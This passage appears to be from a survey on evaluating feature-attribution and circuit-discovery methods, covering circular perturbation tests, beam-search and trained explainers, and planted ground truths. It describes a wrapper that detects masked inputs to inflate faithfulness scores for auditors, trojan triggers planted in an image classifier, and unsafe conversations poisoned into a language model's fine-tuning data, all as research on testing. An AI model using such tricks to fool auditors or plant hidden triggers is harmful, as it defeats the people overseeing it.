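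This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had been misranked under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, and the median successful selection at this level covered 17 connections.

Only the circuits' context changed, so the context did contribute to these misrankings. But 96% is not an estimate of how many misrankings it causes, because the pairs were selected and 50 attempts give a search many chances to succeed. If the same search could also reverse most *correct* rankings, the result would show mainly that rankings are fragile. Geng and colleagues present restoration as a diagnosis rather than a better score, because the restored activations may provide information that the circuit could not compute itself.

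$Q$ is used to decide which circuit is better, but it has the same weakness as the score it is used to evaluate. It measures agreement under resampling, so it also depends on an altered context. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling identify different circuits as good, but not that resampling is right. On a task of completing Python documentation, the published circuit agrees with the model on only 34% of the answers by this measure, and several discovery methods found circuits with a higher average. Those circuits may be better, or they may just do better under resampling.

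The two scores can also disagree without any distortion. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.90 and 0.10. The KL divergence from the model is 0.0008 for the first circuit and 0.49 for the second, so the first is far more faithful. But the first circuit's answer is "John", so $Q$ favours the second on this prompt. If such cases decided the comparison between the circuits, Geng and colleagues would count a misranking, although the first circuit arguably describes the model better. They acknowledge that small changes near a decision boundary can flip an answer, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

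## Whether the test is circular

Geng and colleagues judged one ablation score by another because they had no independent measure of a circuit's quality. Critics see a similar problem in every perturbation test of an attribution method. They make three different charges:

- The method and the test perform the same intervention, so a high score shows only that the two agree.
- A researcher can optimize the score directly, without explaining the model any better.
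- "Importance" means whatever the test measures, so the test cannot fail.

### When the method and the test do the same thing

On text, occlusion removes one word at a time and scores each word by how much the predicted probability falls. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, argue that no other method can beat it on two common tests. One test removes each word on its own and computes the rank correlation between the drops in probability and the method's scores. Occlusion's scores are these drops, so its correlation is always 1. The other test removes the top-ranked word and checks whether the predicted class changes.

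The argument for the second test holds only for two classes. With two classes, the prediction changes when the predicted class's probability falls below 0.5, and occlusion ranks first the word whose removal lowers that probability most. Suppose instead that a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Removing word A changes them to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and removing word B changes them to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Occlusion ranks A first, although only removing B changes the predicted class. The experiments in the paper used two classes, so this problem doesn't affect them.

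Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, extend the charge of circularity to perturbation tests in general. They argue that removing the top-ranked words and recording the drop is itself a way of scoring words, and that it is the same as occlusion when only one word is removed. The test therefore measures how similar two attribution methods are rather than whether either is faithful.

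They tested this on a BERT classifier of film reviews with three methods that remove words differently. Leave-one-out deletes the word. Marg replaces it with words that a language model considers likely in that position, and averages over them. HEDGE scores a span of text by replacing all the other words with a padding token. The researchers then varied what the test did to the words, and report these scores, where higher is better:

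| Attribution method | Test deletes words | Test samples likely words | Test pads words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method came first under the replacement closest to its own. The deletion and sampling results are the cleaner evidence, because the padding test also differed in which words it replaced, padding those that a method ranked as *unimportant*. Marg's lead under sampling is also small. But the same methods came first when scored by area under the deletion curve, and the pattern fits the reversals that Picard and colleagues and Wickstrøm and colleagues later found on images.

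*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) reports that the developers of the M4 benchmark acknowledged that LIME resembles some of their tests and that this may skew the results.

Still, a method that uses the same intervention as the test does not always score best. Zhou and Shah also scored methods by comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over all the steps of the curves. This test deletes words, as their version of occlusion does, yet occlusion scored only 0.469. LIME scored 0.649, SHAP 0.578 and integrated gradients 0.481. Only the plain gradient scored lower than occlusion, at 0.218. Occlusion deletes words one at a time, while the curves delete them together, so occlusion provides no information about words that can replace one another. It does best on the two tests that also remove one word at a time.

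Ju and colleagues' other two logic traps concern tests that don't perturb the input to measure importance, and neither trap is circular. One is to assume that the words people mark as important are the ones the model used. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, then removed the questions, and the model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. People would certainly mark the question as relevant, but this model often didn't need it. The other trap is to call a method unreliable because it gives different scores for two sentences with similar meanings. The model may have processed the sentences differently, even if it put them in the same class.

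### Attribution as prediction

The best reply to the critics is that an attribution is a forecast. If a score predicts how far the output will fall after a removal, testing it requires removing something and measuring the change. This is no more circular than checking a rain forecast by measuring rain, because in both cases the prediction must be made before the measurement.

On this view, the tester needs interventions that the method hasn't already used. Suppose the tester draws subsets $S$ of the parts to keep from a distribution $P$, and the attribution scores predict an output $g(S)$ for each. The average error on new draws is

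$$\mathbb{E}_{S \sim P}\left[\left(f(S) - g(S)\right)^2\right]$$

Datamodels and LDS use the same intervention and even the same distribution of subsets, but the test is still informative because it uses new subsets. It is ordinary held-out prediction, and a method can fail it badly. A datamodel for CIFAR-10 has 50,000 coefficients, one for each training image. If it were fitted to the results of only 10,000 retrained networks, a linear function could match every result exactly even if the results were random numbers. It would then fail on new random halves of the data.

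The either-or model, which outputs 1 if part A or part B is present, shows another way to fail. If a method keeps each part with probability ½ and fits a linear function by least squares, it gets

$$g = 0.25 + 0.5\,x_A + 0.5\,x_B$$

This function predicts 1.25 with both parts, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither. The correct outputs are 1, 1 and 0, so every prediction is wrong by 0.25 and the average squared error is 0.0625. More data would not help, because no linear function can do better on these subsets.

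Whether an error is small also depends on which subsets the tester draws. When the tester keeps half of the parts, always predicting the average output of 0.75 gives an error of 0.1875, three times the fitted function's 0.0625. When the tester keeps 90% of the parts, the output is nearly always 1, and always predicting the average of 0.99 gives an error of 0.0099. The fitted function's error is still 0.0625, more than six times as large. A method can therefore pass a fair test on new draws from one distribution and do worse than a constant on another.

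Datamodels also predicted the effects of targeted removals, which leave training sets very different from the random halves used to fit the datamodels. This result supports a broader claim than the linear datamodeling score (LDS) does. By contrast, Park and colleagues tuned TRAK's threshold on LDS. Unless they used separate retrained networks for the tuning, the reported LDS partly reflects tuning to the test.

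For circuits, testing on new prompts provides only some of this protection. A search that repeatedly ablates components can overfit to its prompts, and testing on other prompts would reveal this. But if the search and the test replace activations with the same averages, a circuit that works unusually well with those averages will also do so on the new prompts.

The forecasting defence is weakest for a deletion curve on a single input. The ranking determines every removal, and the attribution method has the same model and input as the tester, so it can run the whole test in advance. Zhou and Shah contrast this with measuring a classifier's accuracy, where the tester has the correct label and the classifier doesn't.

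### Searching for the best ranking

Zhou and Shah asked why, if a metric measures the quality of an explanation, we shouldn't search for the explanation with the highest score. They call a metric solvable if such a search is possible, and say that an explanation solves the metric if no other explanation scores higher.

They chose comprehensiveness minus sufficiency as the target. This score depends only on how the words are ranked, but a sentence in their data has 19 words on average, which can be ranked in about $10^{17}$ ways. They therefore used beam search, keeping the best 100 partial rankings at each step. Edin and colleagues later also used beam search to estimate the best reachable score.

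On a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, the search scored 0.720, against 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method. It did better on both parts of the target, with a comprehensiveness of 0.740 against 0.682 and a sufficiency of 0.020 against 0.033. It took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. When it kept only one partial ranking, the search still scored 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds per sentence.

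A search can find rankings that exploit one metric and do badly on everything else. Here are the results on four metrics that the search did not optimize:

| Method | Top word changes the class | Words removed before the class changes | Single-deletion correlation | Insertion correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| Occlusion | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
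| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| Random | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Lower is better in the second column of results and higher is better in the others. The beam search came first on the second measure and nearly first on the first measure, but it clearly lost to both occlusion and LIME on the single-deletion correlation. These results are respectable, but all four metrics still delete words from the same sentences, so they are closely related to the target.

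The insertion correlation gave its best score to random rankings, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a fundamental flaw in the metric. The metric adds words from least to most important and measures how steadily the output rises. Under a good ranking, the first words should barely change the output, so small random fluctuations determine most of the order of the outputs. For example, outputs of 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.90 give a rank correlation of only 0.5. A random ranking can spread the important words evenly and produce a steady rise.

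Zhou and Shah also checked whether the search had found words that mattered only in one partial sentence. They added random noise to each word's rank, with a standard deviation of up to four places. The search's scores fell slightly faster than other methods' on two metrics but stayed competitive. This suggests that its rankings don't depend on a few coincidences, at least for this model and dataset.

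The beam search did less well on a test with hidden answers. The researchers changed the training texts so that a new model had to rely on inserted or replaced words, then checked whether each method ranked those words highest. When they inserted whole sentences into the texts of only one class, the beam search did best, ranking 92% of the inserted words at the top, against 84% for LIME. When they inserted sentences into both classes, it ranked only 67% at the top, fewer than LIME, occlusion and even the plain gradient, which had been last on the target metric. An explanation with the best possible score on a removal test is therefore not always the best at finding the words a model relies on.

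### Methods trained on the curves

Two methods from 2026 optimize insertion and deletion openly, using a second network that learns to draw heat maps. The classifier stays frozen throughout.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) proposes Ra-NEM. At each training step, Ra-NEM keeps a random number of top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with zeros, a blurred image or noise, and adjusts the heat map to raise the probability of the original class. The test used zeros for deletion and blurring for insertion, so Ra-NEM had been trained with both. But it had been trained on different photographs, and it produced each heat map for the test photographs in one pass, without trying any removals.

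Ra-NEM had the highest average difference between the insertion and deletion areas, 0.494. It ranked first on three of the four classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. The test is therefore not a tautology, since a method trained on it can still lose. The researchers think Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts a heat map from what it learned in training and doesn't measure the model's response to the new image.

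*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar network, AHA, and tested it with and without extra optimization on each test image. Its closest competitor was TIS, which removes groups of patches from a vision transformer and records the change in output. MDA also optimizes the insertion and deletion metrics, but separately for each image.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Average drop after masking the background |
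|---|---|---|
| MDA | 0.456 | 48.7% |
| AHA, one pass | 0.473 | 15.9% |
| TIS | 0.496 | 11.2% |
| AHA, three optimization steps on the test image | 0.527 | 12.5% |

AHA was behind TIS when it used only what it had learned from other images. Three steps of optimization on the image being tested put it ahead, but the score was then no longer a held-out prediction. TIS kept its lead on the second metric, which AHA did not optimize and where lower is better. With another classifier, AHA came first on that metric, so its advantage isn't limited to the objective it trained on.

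Schinagl and colleagues warn that optimizing individual pixels could exploit weaknesses in the classifier, so they rank square regions during training, between 49 and 784 per image. They also vary the grid's size and position and penalize isolated peaks. They describe both metrics as proxies for the quality of an explanation.

### Changing the model without changing the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues left the explanations unchanged and altered the model in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023). Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize it. Schuff and colleagues report a similar decline in the usefulness of scores on a question-answering leaderboard, although those scores compare explanations with human annotations.

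Hsia and colleagues exploited the fact that a text with its most important words missing looks different from an ordinary text. Their wrapper works in three steps:

1. Train a BERT model to recognize whether an input is an ordinary text, an explanation on its own, or a text without its explanation. In the last two cases, the detector also identifies the label to which the explanation belongs.
2. Pass ordinary texts to the original model.
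3. For an explanation on its own, output a probability of 1 for its label. For a text without its explanation, output 0 for that label.

If the original model's confidence is $c$, comprehensiveness can be at most $c$, which it reaches when the probability without the explanation is 0. Under the sign convention where higher sufficiency is better, the maximum sufficiency is $1 - c$. The sum of the two scores is therefore at most 1, and a perfect detector reaches this limit.

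The wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of explanations on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention weights, from 0.26 to 0.83 for integrated gradients and from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME. Random explanations rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any real method scored without the wrapper. The model's accuracy on ordinary reviews and its explanations of them did not change. The results table lists the same scores for random explanations on a second dataset, so one entry may be a copying error, but the other methods' scores rose on both datasets.

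The claim that the explanations stayed the same holds for attention weights, because they come from the run on the intact text, which the wrapper doesn't change. It also holds for LIME if LIME runs on the original model inside the wrapper. But an auditor who ran LIME on the wrapped model from outside could get a different explanation, because LIME runs the model on many masked texts and the detector might recognize some of them.

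The comprehensiveness score of 0.89 is a correct measurement of the wrapped model, whose output does collapse when the explanation is missing. But the model's behavior on masked texts doesn't show how it handles ordinary ones. Hase and colleagues had argued that training doesn't determine how a model responds to unfamiliar inputs, and the wrapper shows how far a developer can exploit this freedom. The attack matters much more when a company reports the score of its own model than when an independent tester compares several methods on a model that nobody built to pass the test.

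Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, which scores explanations with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. It is meant to catch explanations that encode the answer instead of giving evidence for it, such as one that highlights a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. They report that explanations manipulated with two simple encoding schemes still got optimal scores.

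Adjusting the test can also change the score, even when the model and the explanation stay the same. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that faithfulness metrics have at least three settings to choose. Metrics that check whether a heat map falls inside a marked region usually have one or none, so they are harder to manipulate this way.

### Reaching the same output by another route

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, kept the model frozen and optimized the explanation. Their method, EQO, searches for the mask that gives the original class the highest logit at each of five amounts of visible image, from 10% to 90%. Each smaller mask must fit inside the next larger one, and the heat map is the average of the five masks. They built EQO as a demonstration, not as a recommended way to explain a model.

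On ImageNet, EQO had an insertion area of 0.729 with VGG16 and 0.849 with ResNet50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best of the established methods. But EQO's heat maps were fragmented. Its *deletion* areas were also the worst of all the methods, so anyone who looked at both curves would have had reason to be suspicious.

The researchers suspected that the partly masked images produced the right class through features that the model had not used on the original photograph. They call this pathway rerouting, and tested for it with an ablation:

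1. Run the model on the intact photograph.
2. Set channels in one of the last layers to zero, always choosing the channel whose removal lowers the predicted probability most, until the probability has halved.
3. Draw the insertion curve again with the same channels set to zero.
4. Divide the new area by the original one. The result, $\rho$, is the share of the score that survives.

When the channels that supported the original prediction were zeroed, EQO kept 79% of its score on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50, while the other methods in the main comparison kept between 36% and 46%. Zeroing the same number of random channels left almost every score intact. Zhang and McMillan conclude that EQO's score depends much less than the others on the channels that supported the original prediction.

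However, $\rho$ can also be high when the optimized image uses no new route. Suppose the predicted class's lead over its only rival is the sum of the contributions from two groups of channels, S and T, and a constant. On the original photograph, S contributes 3, T contributes 4 and the constant is −5, so the lead is 2 and the probability is 0.88. Zeroing S lowers the lead to −1 and the probability to 0.27, so the search stops. Now suppose an optimized image doubles the activation of every channel. The lead becomes 6 + 8 − 5 = 9, and zeroing S lowers it only to 3, which is a probability of 0.95. The optimized image therefore keeps 95% of its score, even though it uses the same channels in the same proportions as the photograph.

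Stronger activation may explain some of EQO's result. On VGG16, EQO's internal activations were much further from the originals than those of integrated gradients (an average squared difference of 3.62 against 1.17), but their direction changed less. Stronger activation would produce this kind of difference. It can't be the whole explanation, because EQO's activations also pointed in a different direction from the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.34, where 1 means the same direction.

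A second, more direct check started from completely black images. Unconstrained optimization produced the requested class for 93% to 100% of the targets, depending on the network. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the optimization must have created it.

Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that $\rho$ depends on the chosen layer, the stopping point and the use of zeros, which can put the network in an unnatural state. Replacing the channels with their averages instead sometimes gave ratios above 1. The score used to diagnose misleading perturbation scores is therefore itself a perturbation score, with its own replacement value. On a vision transformer, a version that masks patches gave EQO 0.453, slightly below two ordinary attribution methods, so it did not reveal the problem there, although the black-image check did.

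The proposed remedy blocks any step of the optimization that would move an internal activation away from its value on the original photograph. The strictest version reached insertion areas of 0.512 and 0.590, still slightly above those of the best established methods, and almost never produced a class from a black image. Much of EQO's lead therefore came from changes that the remedy prevents.

Huang and Chan draw a related distinction for language models. One of their tests lets the model recompute its attention after the removal, which shows what effect words could have in the altered text. Another keeps the attention from the original text, so the output changes mainly because the content of the removed words is gone. This prevents one kind of rerouting, but it also combines attention from the original run with other computations from the altered run.

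Zhou and Shah's search found little sign of exploitation, while EQO's found a lot. This is probably largely because ranking 19 whole words leaves far fewer ways to mislead a model than adjusting the visibility of 50,000 pixels. Schinagl and colleagues' decision to train on regions instead of pixels fits this explanation.

### When the test defines importance

The third charge is true of some tests. Sarpong and Commey give the example of checking whether a method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the reference input. Integrated gradients satisfies this condition by construction, so the check can't show whether its scores are right for a particular model.

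The condition is also very weak. The three-part model from the first section, $f = 1 + 4x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3$, outputs 6 with all parts present and 1 with none. The correct scores, 4, 2 and −1, add up to the difference of 5. The scores 0, 0 and 5 do too, so they pass the check, although they give all the credit to the only part that lowers the output.

Zhou and Shah make a more general claim, which they call the duality of definition and evaluation. Every metric can serve as a definition of the best explanation, namely the one with the highest score. Every attribution method can also serve as a metric. If the method gives an input $x$ the scores $d(x)$, the metric for any other explanation $e$ is

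$$m(x, e) = -\lVert e - d(x) \rVert$$

The method automatically gets the best possible score on this metric. Some argue that, in theory, it makes no difference whether researchers use a concept as a definition or as a test.

The duality is mathematically sound, but it doesn't make all metrics equally informative about the model. A metric built from LIME in this way shows only how close an explanation is to LIME's. A comprehensiveness of 0.74 also means that the model's probability fell by 0.74 on average as the tester deleted words in a certain order, which is true however importance is defined. The charge of circularity applies to the further step of calling the explanation faithful because of this number.

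A definition cannot settle which metric to use either, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree, as Shanklin and colleagues showed. If both defined faithfulness, an explanation could be both more and less faithful than another. Researchers also reject metrics on outside evidence, which they could not do if importance meant only a high score. Zhou and Shah, for example, rejected the insertion correlation when random rankings came first on it.

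Zhou and Shah's answer is to test whether explanations help people with tasks such as finding a misleading pattern in the data or auditing a model for fairness. They acknowledge that recent studies cast doubt on whether explanations do help.

### What the method and the test share

How much a shared procedure matters depends on what exactly is shared. Here are some of the pairs from this and earlier sections:

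| Method and metric | Intervention | Replacement value | Subsets | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, single-deletion correlation | Same | Same | Same | Decides the result: always 1 |
| Occlusion, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Same | Same | Mostly different | Small: occlusion came fifth of six |
| Marg, deletion curve with sampled words | Same | Nearly the same | Mostly different | Can decide a close comparison |
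| Beam search, its own target | Same | Same | Same | Decides the result |
| Datamodel, LDS | Same | None needed | New draws from the same distribution | Harmless for predicting random halves |
| Datamodel, targeted removals | Same | None needed | Different | Harmless |
| Ra-NEM, insertion minus deletion | Same | Same | Same kind, on new images | Helps, but Ra-NEM can lose |
| EQO, insertion | Same | Solid colours in the search, black in the test | Similar, on the same image | Decides the result |
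| Circuit search and test, both with mean ablation | Same | Same | Same components, on new prompts | Favours circuits that suit the averages |

Using the same intervention in an attribution method and its test is harmless when the method is meant to predict the effects of that intervention and the test uses new subsets, images or prompts. A hospital that wants to know what happens if it deletes patients' records and retrains its model should prefer a method fitted to the results of deletion and retraining. A score from a test that also deletes records and retrains is relevant because it measures how well the method predicts those results.

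Circularity decides the result when the method has already computed the measurements the test will use to score it. Occlusion has done this for single deletions, and beam search has done it for its target. Circularity can also decide a comparison when only one of the methods shares the test's replacement value or distribution of subsets. If Marg beats leave-one-out by 0.013 when words are replaced with sampled ones and loses by 0.064 when words are deleted, each result shows which method better predicts that change to the text, not which method is more faithful.

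## Testing against models whose answer is known

A planted ground truth can help with comparisons that removal tests don't settle. Researchers build the data or the model so that the output has to depend on a part they chose, then check whether an attribution method finds that part. The method has no access to the answer, so it can't run the test in advance.

### Inserting a feature the model has to use

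If a researcher adds a watermark to every X-ray that shows cancer, a model may still ignore it and diagnose from the tissue. An earlier dataset of dogs and birds had this flaw. Each class had its own backgrounds, which correct heat maps were expected to mark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on this dataset and found that it was highly accurate on either the animals or the backgrounds alone.

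Their own procedure weakens the natural route first:

1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise.
2. Change part of the image according to the new label, for instance by adding a watermark to the positive images.
3. Train a model and check that its accuracy is above $\max(r, 1-r)$, the most it could expect without using the change.
4. Compute the share of the attribution that falls inside the changed region $F$:

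$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |a_i|}{\sum_{i} |a_i|}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the labels are coin tosses, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark.

The region must also include places where a watermark could have been. If positive images have one at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a model can recognize a negative image by its empty top edge. Then a heat map that marks this edge is correct.

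Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell apart pairs of similar bird species with $r = 0.5$. The planted change was blurring, noise, a watermark, or a shift in brightness or hue. Seventy networks exceeded 95% accuracy, but none of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random heat map.

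The methods often highlighted a watermark better than the spot where one was missing. SHAP also found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, although people need more help with the faint ones.

Attention weights did worse on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in reviews labeled negative. The models reached over 97% accuracy, so they were clearly relying on the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs.

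The target of 100% is a little too strict, however, because high accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses *only* the planted feature. Suppose the positive class's score exceeds the negative class's by $6m + 2b$, where $m$ is 1 or −1 depending on the watermark and $b$ is 1 or −1 depending on the bird's shape. The sign always matches $m$, so accuracy is 100%, yet a quarter of the correct attribution belongs to the bird. Training on random labels gives a network little reason to learn a term like $2b$, so this probably explains only a small part of the shortfall.

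For labels that are only partly random, Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide accuracy between the features and derive a minimum share for the watermark. With $r = 0.8$ and a perfect model, accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the watermark, and at most 0.8 with the bird alone. The watermark therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least 0.2 if it comes second. The average is at least 0.35, which is 70% of the total gain of 0.5. In general, the minimum share is $1.5 - r$.

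SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but its attribution to the other changes did not. SHAP divides up a single output, not accuracy over a dataset, so this doesn't prove an error.

### Disconnecting parts of the image

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele changed the network instead of the data. Their test, DiFull, arranges four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid. Each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so the other three cannot affect its score. We therefore know, without running an intervention, that any attribution to those three is wrong.

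The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the connected photograph. A uniform map scores 25%. Two opposite corners show the same class, to detect methods that mark anything resembling the class whether or not the model used it. Rao and colleagues tested 2,000 heat maps per method on two ImageNet classifiers.

Gradient methods were almost perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering such a pixel changes nothing. Grad-CAM often marked both copies of the repeated class, because it averages gradients over the whole grid before weighting the activations.

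These near-perfect scores are weak evidence that the gradient methods are good. In an older version of the test, which passes the whole grid through an ordinary network, the same methods placed positive attribution almost as often outside the right photograph as inside it. DiFull can prove that a method marks irrelevant regions, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure the quality of the attribution *within* the connected photograph. For example, a method that marked one arbitrary pixel there would get a perfect score.

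RISE did poorly, although it had beaten Grad-CAM on deletion and insertion in the paper that introduced it. Part of the reason is probably the way RISE defines its scores. It gives each pixel the average output over the masked copies that keep that pixel. For a disconnected pixel, this is simply the average output over all copies, which isn't zero. If it is 0.3, and pixels in the connected photograph average 0.5, the DiFull score is

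$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 3 \times 0.3} \approx 0.36$$

RISE would still rank every relevant pixel above every irrelevant one. A deletion curve depends only on that ranking, so it would show no fault, but DiFull penalizes the constant offset. With a limited number of masks (1,000 in this experiment), random noise can also spoil the ranking.

### Planting a trojan

A trojan is a fault planted in a network to make it give a chosen output when a trigger appears. Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier by altering a small part of its training data (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*). For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made the classifier label it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

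Four of the trojans used a 64 × 64 pixel patch as the trigger. Casper and colleagues blurred the edges of the patches so that the network couldn't just learn to detect a sharp border. They then ran 16 attribution methods on images that contained a patch and measured the correlation between each heat map and the patch's outline. Most of the methods did little better than an edge detector, if at all.

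A high success rate shows that the patch causes the output, but not that the network uses all of it. The patch covers 8.2% of the image, so if the network recognized the emoji from a quarter of its area and a heat map marked exactly that quarter, the correlation with the full outline would be only 0.48. A correct heat map may therefore correlate imperfectly with the outline, though this would not excuse a method that ranks below an edge detector.

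Trojans also differ from most natural faults in that they tend to be unusually strong associations, as Casper and colleagues note. Their most realistic trojans, which used ordinary objects present in the photographs, such as forks or doughnuts, worked only 31% to 43% of the time. The patches worked at least 92% of the time, so the trojans with the clearest known answers were also the least natural. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which invited others to use this benchmark, accordingly describes trojans as a basic sanity check.

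### Planting examples in the training data

A common test of training-data attribution methods uses deliberately wrong labels. The tester flips the labels of, say, 100 out of 1,000 training examples, trains a model, and uses the method to score each example's influence on its own loss. The flipped examples should rank near the top. By comparison, checking 100 examples at random would find about 10 flipped ones.

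The problem is that finding wrong labels hardly requires attribution. In logistic regression, the influence function from the first section gives an example with features $\phi$ a self-influence of

$$\frac{1}{n}(1 - p)^2\, \phi^\top H^{-1} \phi$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the example's label. If the model gives correct labels a probability of 0.95 and flipped ones 0.05, the factor $(1-p)^2$ is 361 times as large for the flipped ones. Sorting the examples by their loss would produce much the same list. The tester also knows only which labels are wrong, not which predictions they changed.

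Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) included simple baselines like this in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for language models that has two tasks with planted examples. In the filtering task, they hide fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and fine-tune a model on the mixture. The attribution method scores every training example for its influence on a few held-out unsafe examples, and the unsafe training examples should score highest. A harder version adds refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe conversations but are safe.

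In the factual task, the method must find the training texts that support a fact. Word matching had done well on earlier benchmarks of this kind, so Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting texts, for example Microsoft with Google. This breaks the overlap in wording. It also makes the fact false, so the model is less likely to have learned it elsewhere.

Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The filtering scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and a random order gets about 0.01. The last column is the share of supporting texts among the method's top 50.

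| Method | Filtering | Filtering with refusals added | Supporting texts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildguard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 | – |
| BM25, word matching | – | – | 0.313 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| LESS, gradients adjusted for the optimizer | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.371 | 0.234 | 0.226 |

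Jiao and colleagues count the first three as baselines because they don't estimate the effect of training on an example. The baselines did best on both versions of the filtering task. Wildguard recognizes harmful text without using the fine-tuned model, so a method can do well on this task without identifying what influenced the model.

Jiao and colleagues report that attribution methods consistently beat the baselines on the factual task. Gradient similarity did beat both baselines on all three models, though its lead over representation similarity on this model was only 0.001. But LESS and the dot product of gradients found fewer supporting texts than representation similarity did on this model.

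To check that the unsafe examples mattered, Jiao and colleagues also fine-tuned models without them. Adding the examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of severely unsafe answers from 32.0% to 40.7% on one set of harmful prompts, from 62.0% to 86.0% on a second, and from 56.0% to 60.0% on a third. The examples had an effect as a group, but most of the unsafe answers had another source. On the third set, a method that attributed much of the unsafe behavior to something other than the planted examples might have been right.

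### Training a network to contain a known circuit

The transformers that Tracr compiles have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, and a discovery method that works on them may fail on an ordinary network. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to carry out known algorithms. All but one of the algorithms came from Tracr programs, and the other is a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification.

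The training uses interchange interventions, which are the same as resampling. The researchers assign each step of the algorithm to components of the network. They then replace the result of a step with its value from another input, make the same replacement in the assigned components, and train the network to match the algorithm's output.

This isn't enough to confine the computation to the circuit. Suppose the algorithm computes $3x + 2$, and the network adds up three components:

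$$h = 3x \qquad u = x \qquad v = 2 - x$$

Only $h$ belongs to the planned circuit. The network's output is always correct, and replacing $h$ with its value for another input $s$ gives $3s + 2$, as it should. But $u$ and $v$ also respond to the input, and their effects cancel only when neither is replaced. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replace components outside the circuit during training and penalize any change in the output. In the example, replacing $u$ alone would change the output by $s - x$ and reveal the problem.

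They trained the 16 main models until both kinds of replacement gave the right output in every validation test. To see whether the models behaved like ordinary ones, they used ACDC at various thresholds to choose which components to ablate. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, these models' accuracies after ablation tracked those of ordinarily trained networks more closely than the compiled models' accuracies did.

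Gupta and colleagues then compared five discovery techniques. ACDC recovered the known circuits better than a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons on ordinary models had left the ranking of these two much less clear. EAP-IG was highly competitive with ACDC, but plain EAP did poorly.

Even a known answer depends on which intervention is used. As in the Tracr example from the section on circuits, components outside the circuit can contribute a constant, which resampling preserves and zero ablation removes.

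### Do planted answers and perturbation scores agree?

Zhou and Shah scored the same attribution methods in both ways. For the planted tests, they gave film reviews random labels and then inserted a word, inserted a sentence, or replaced common words throughout the text, depending on the new label. The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top when both classes contained planted words:

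| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Inserted word | Inserted sentence | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

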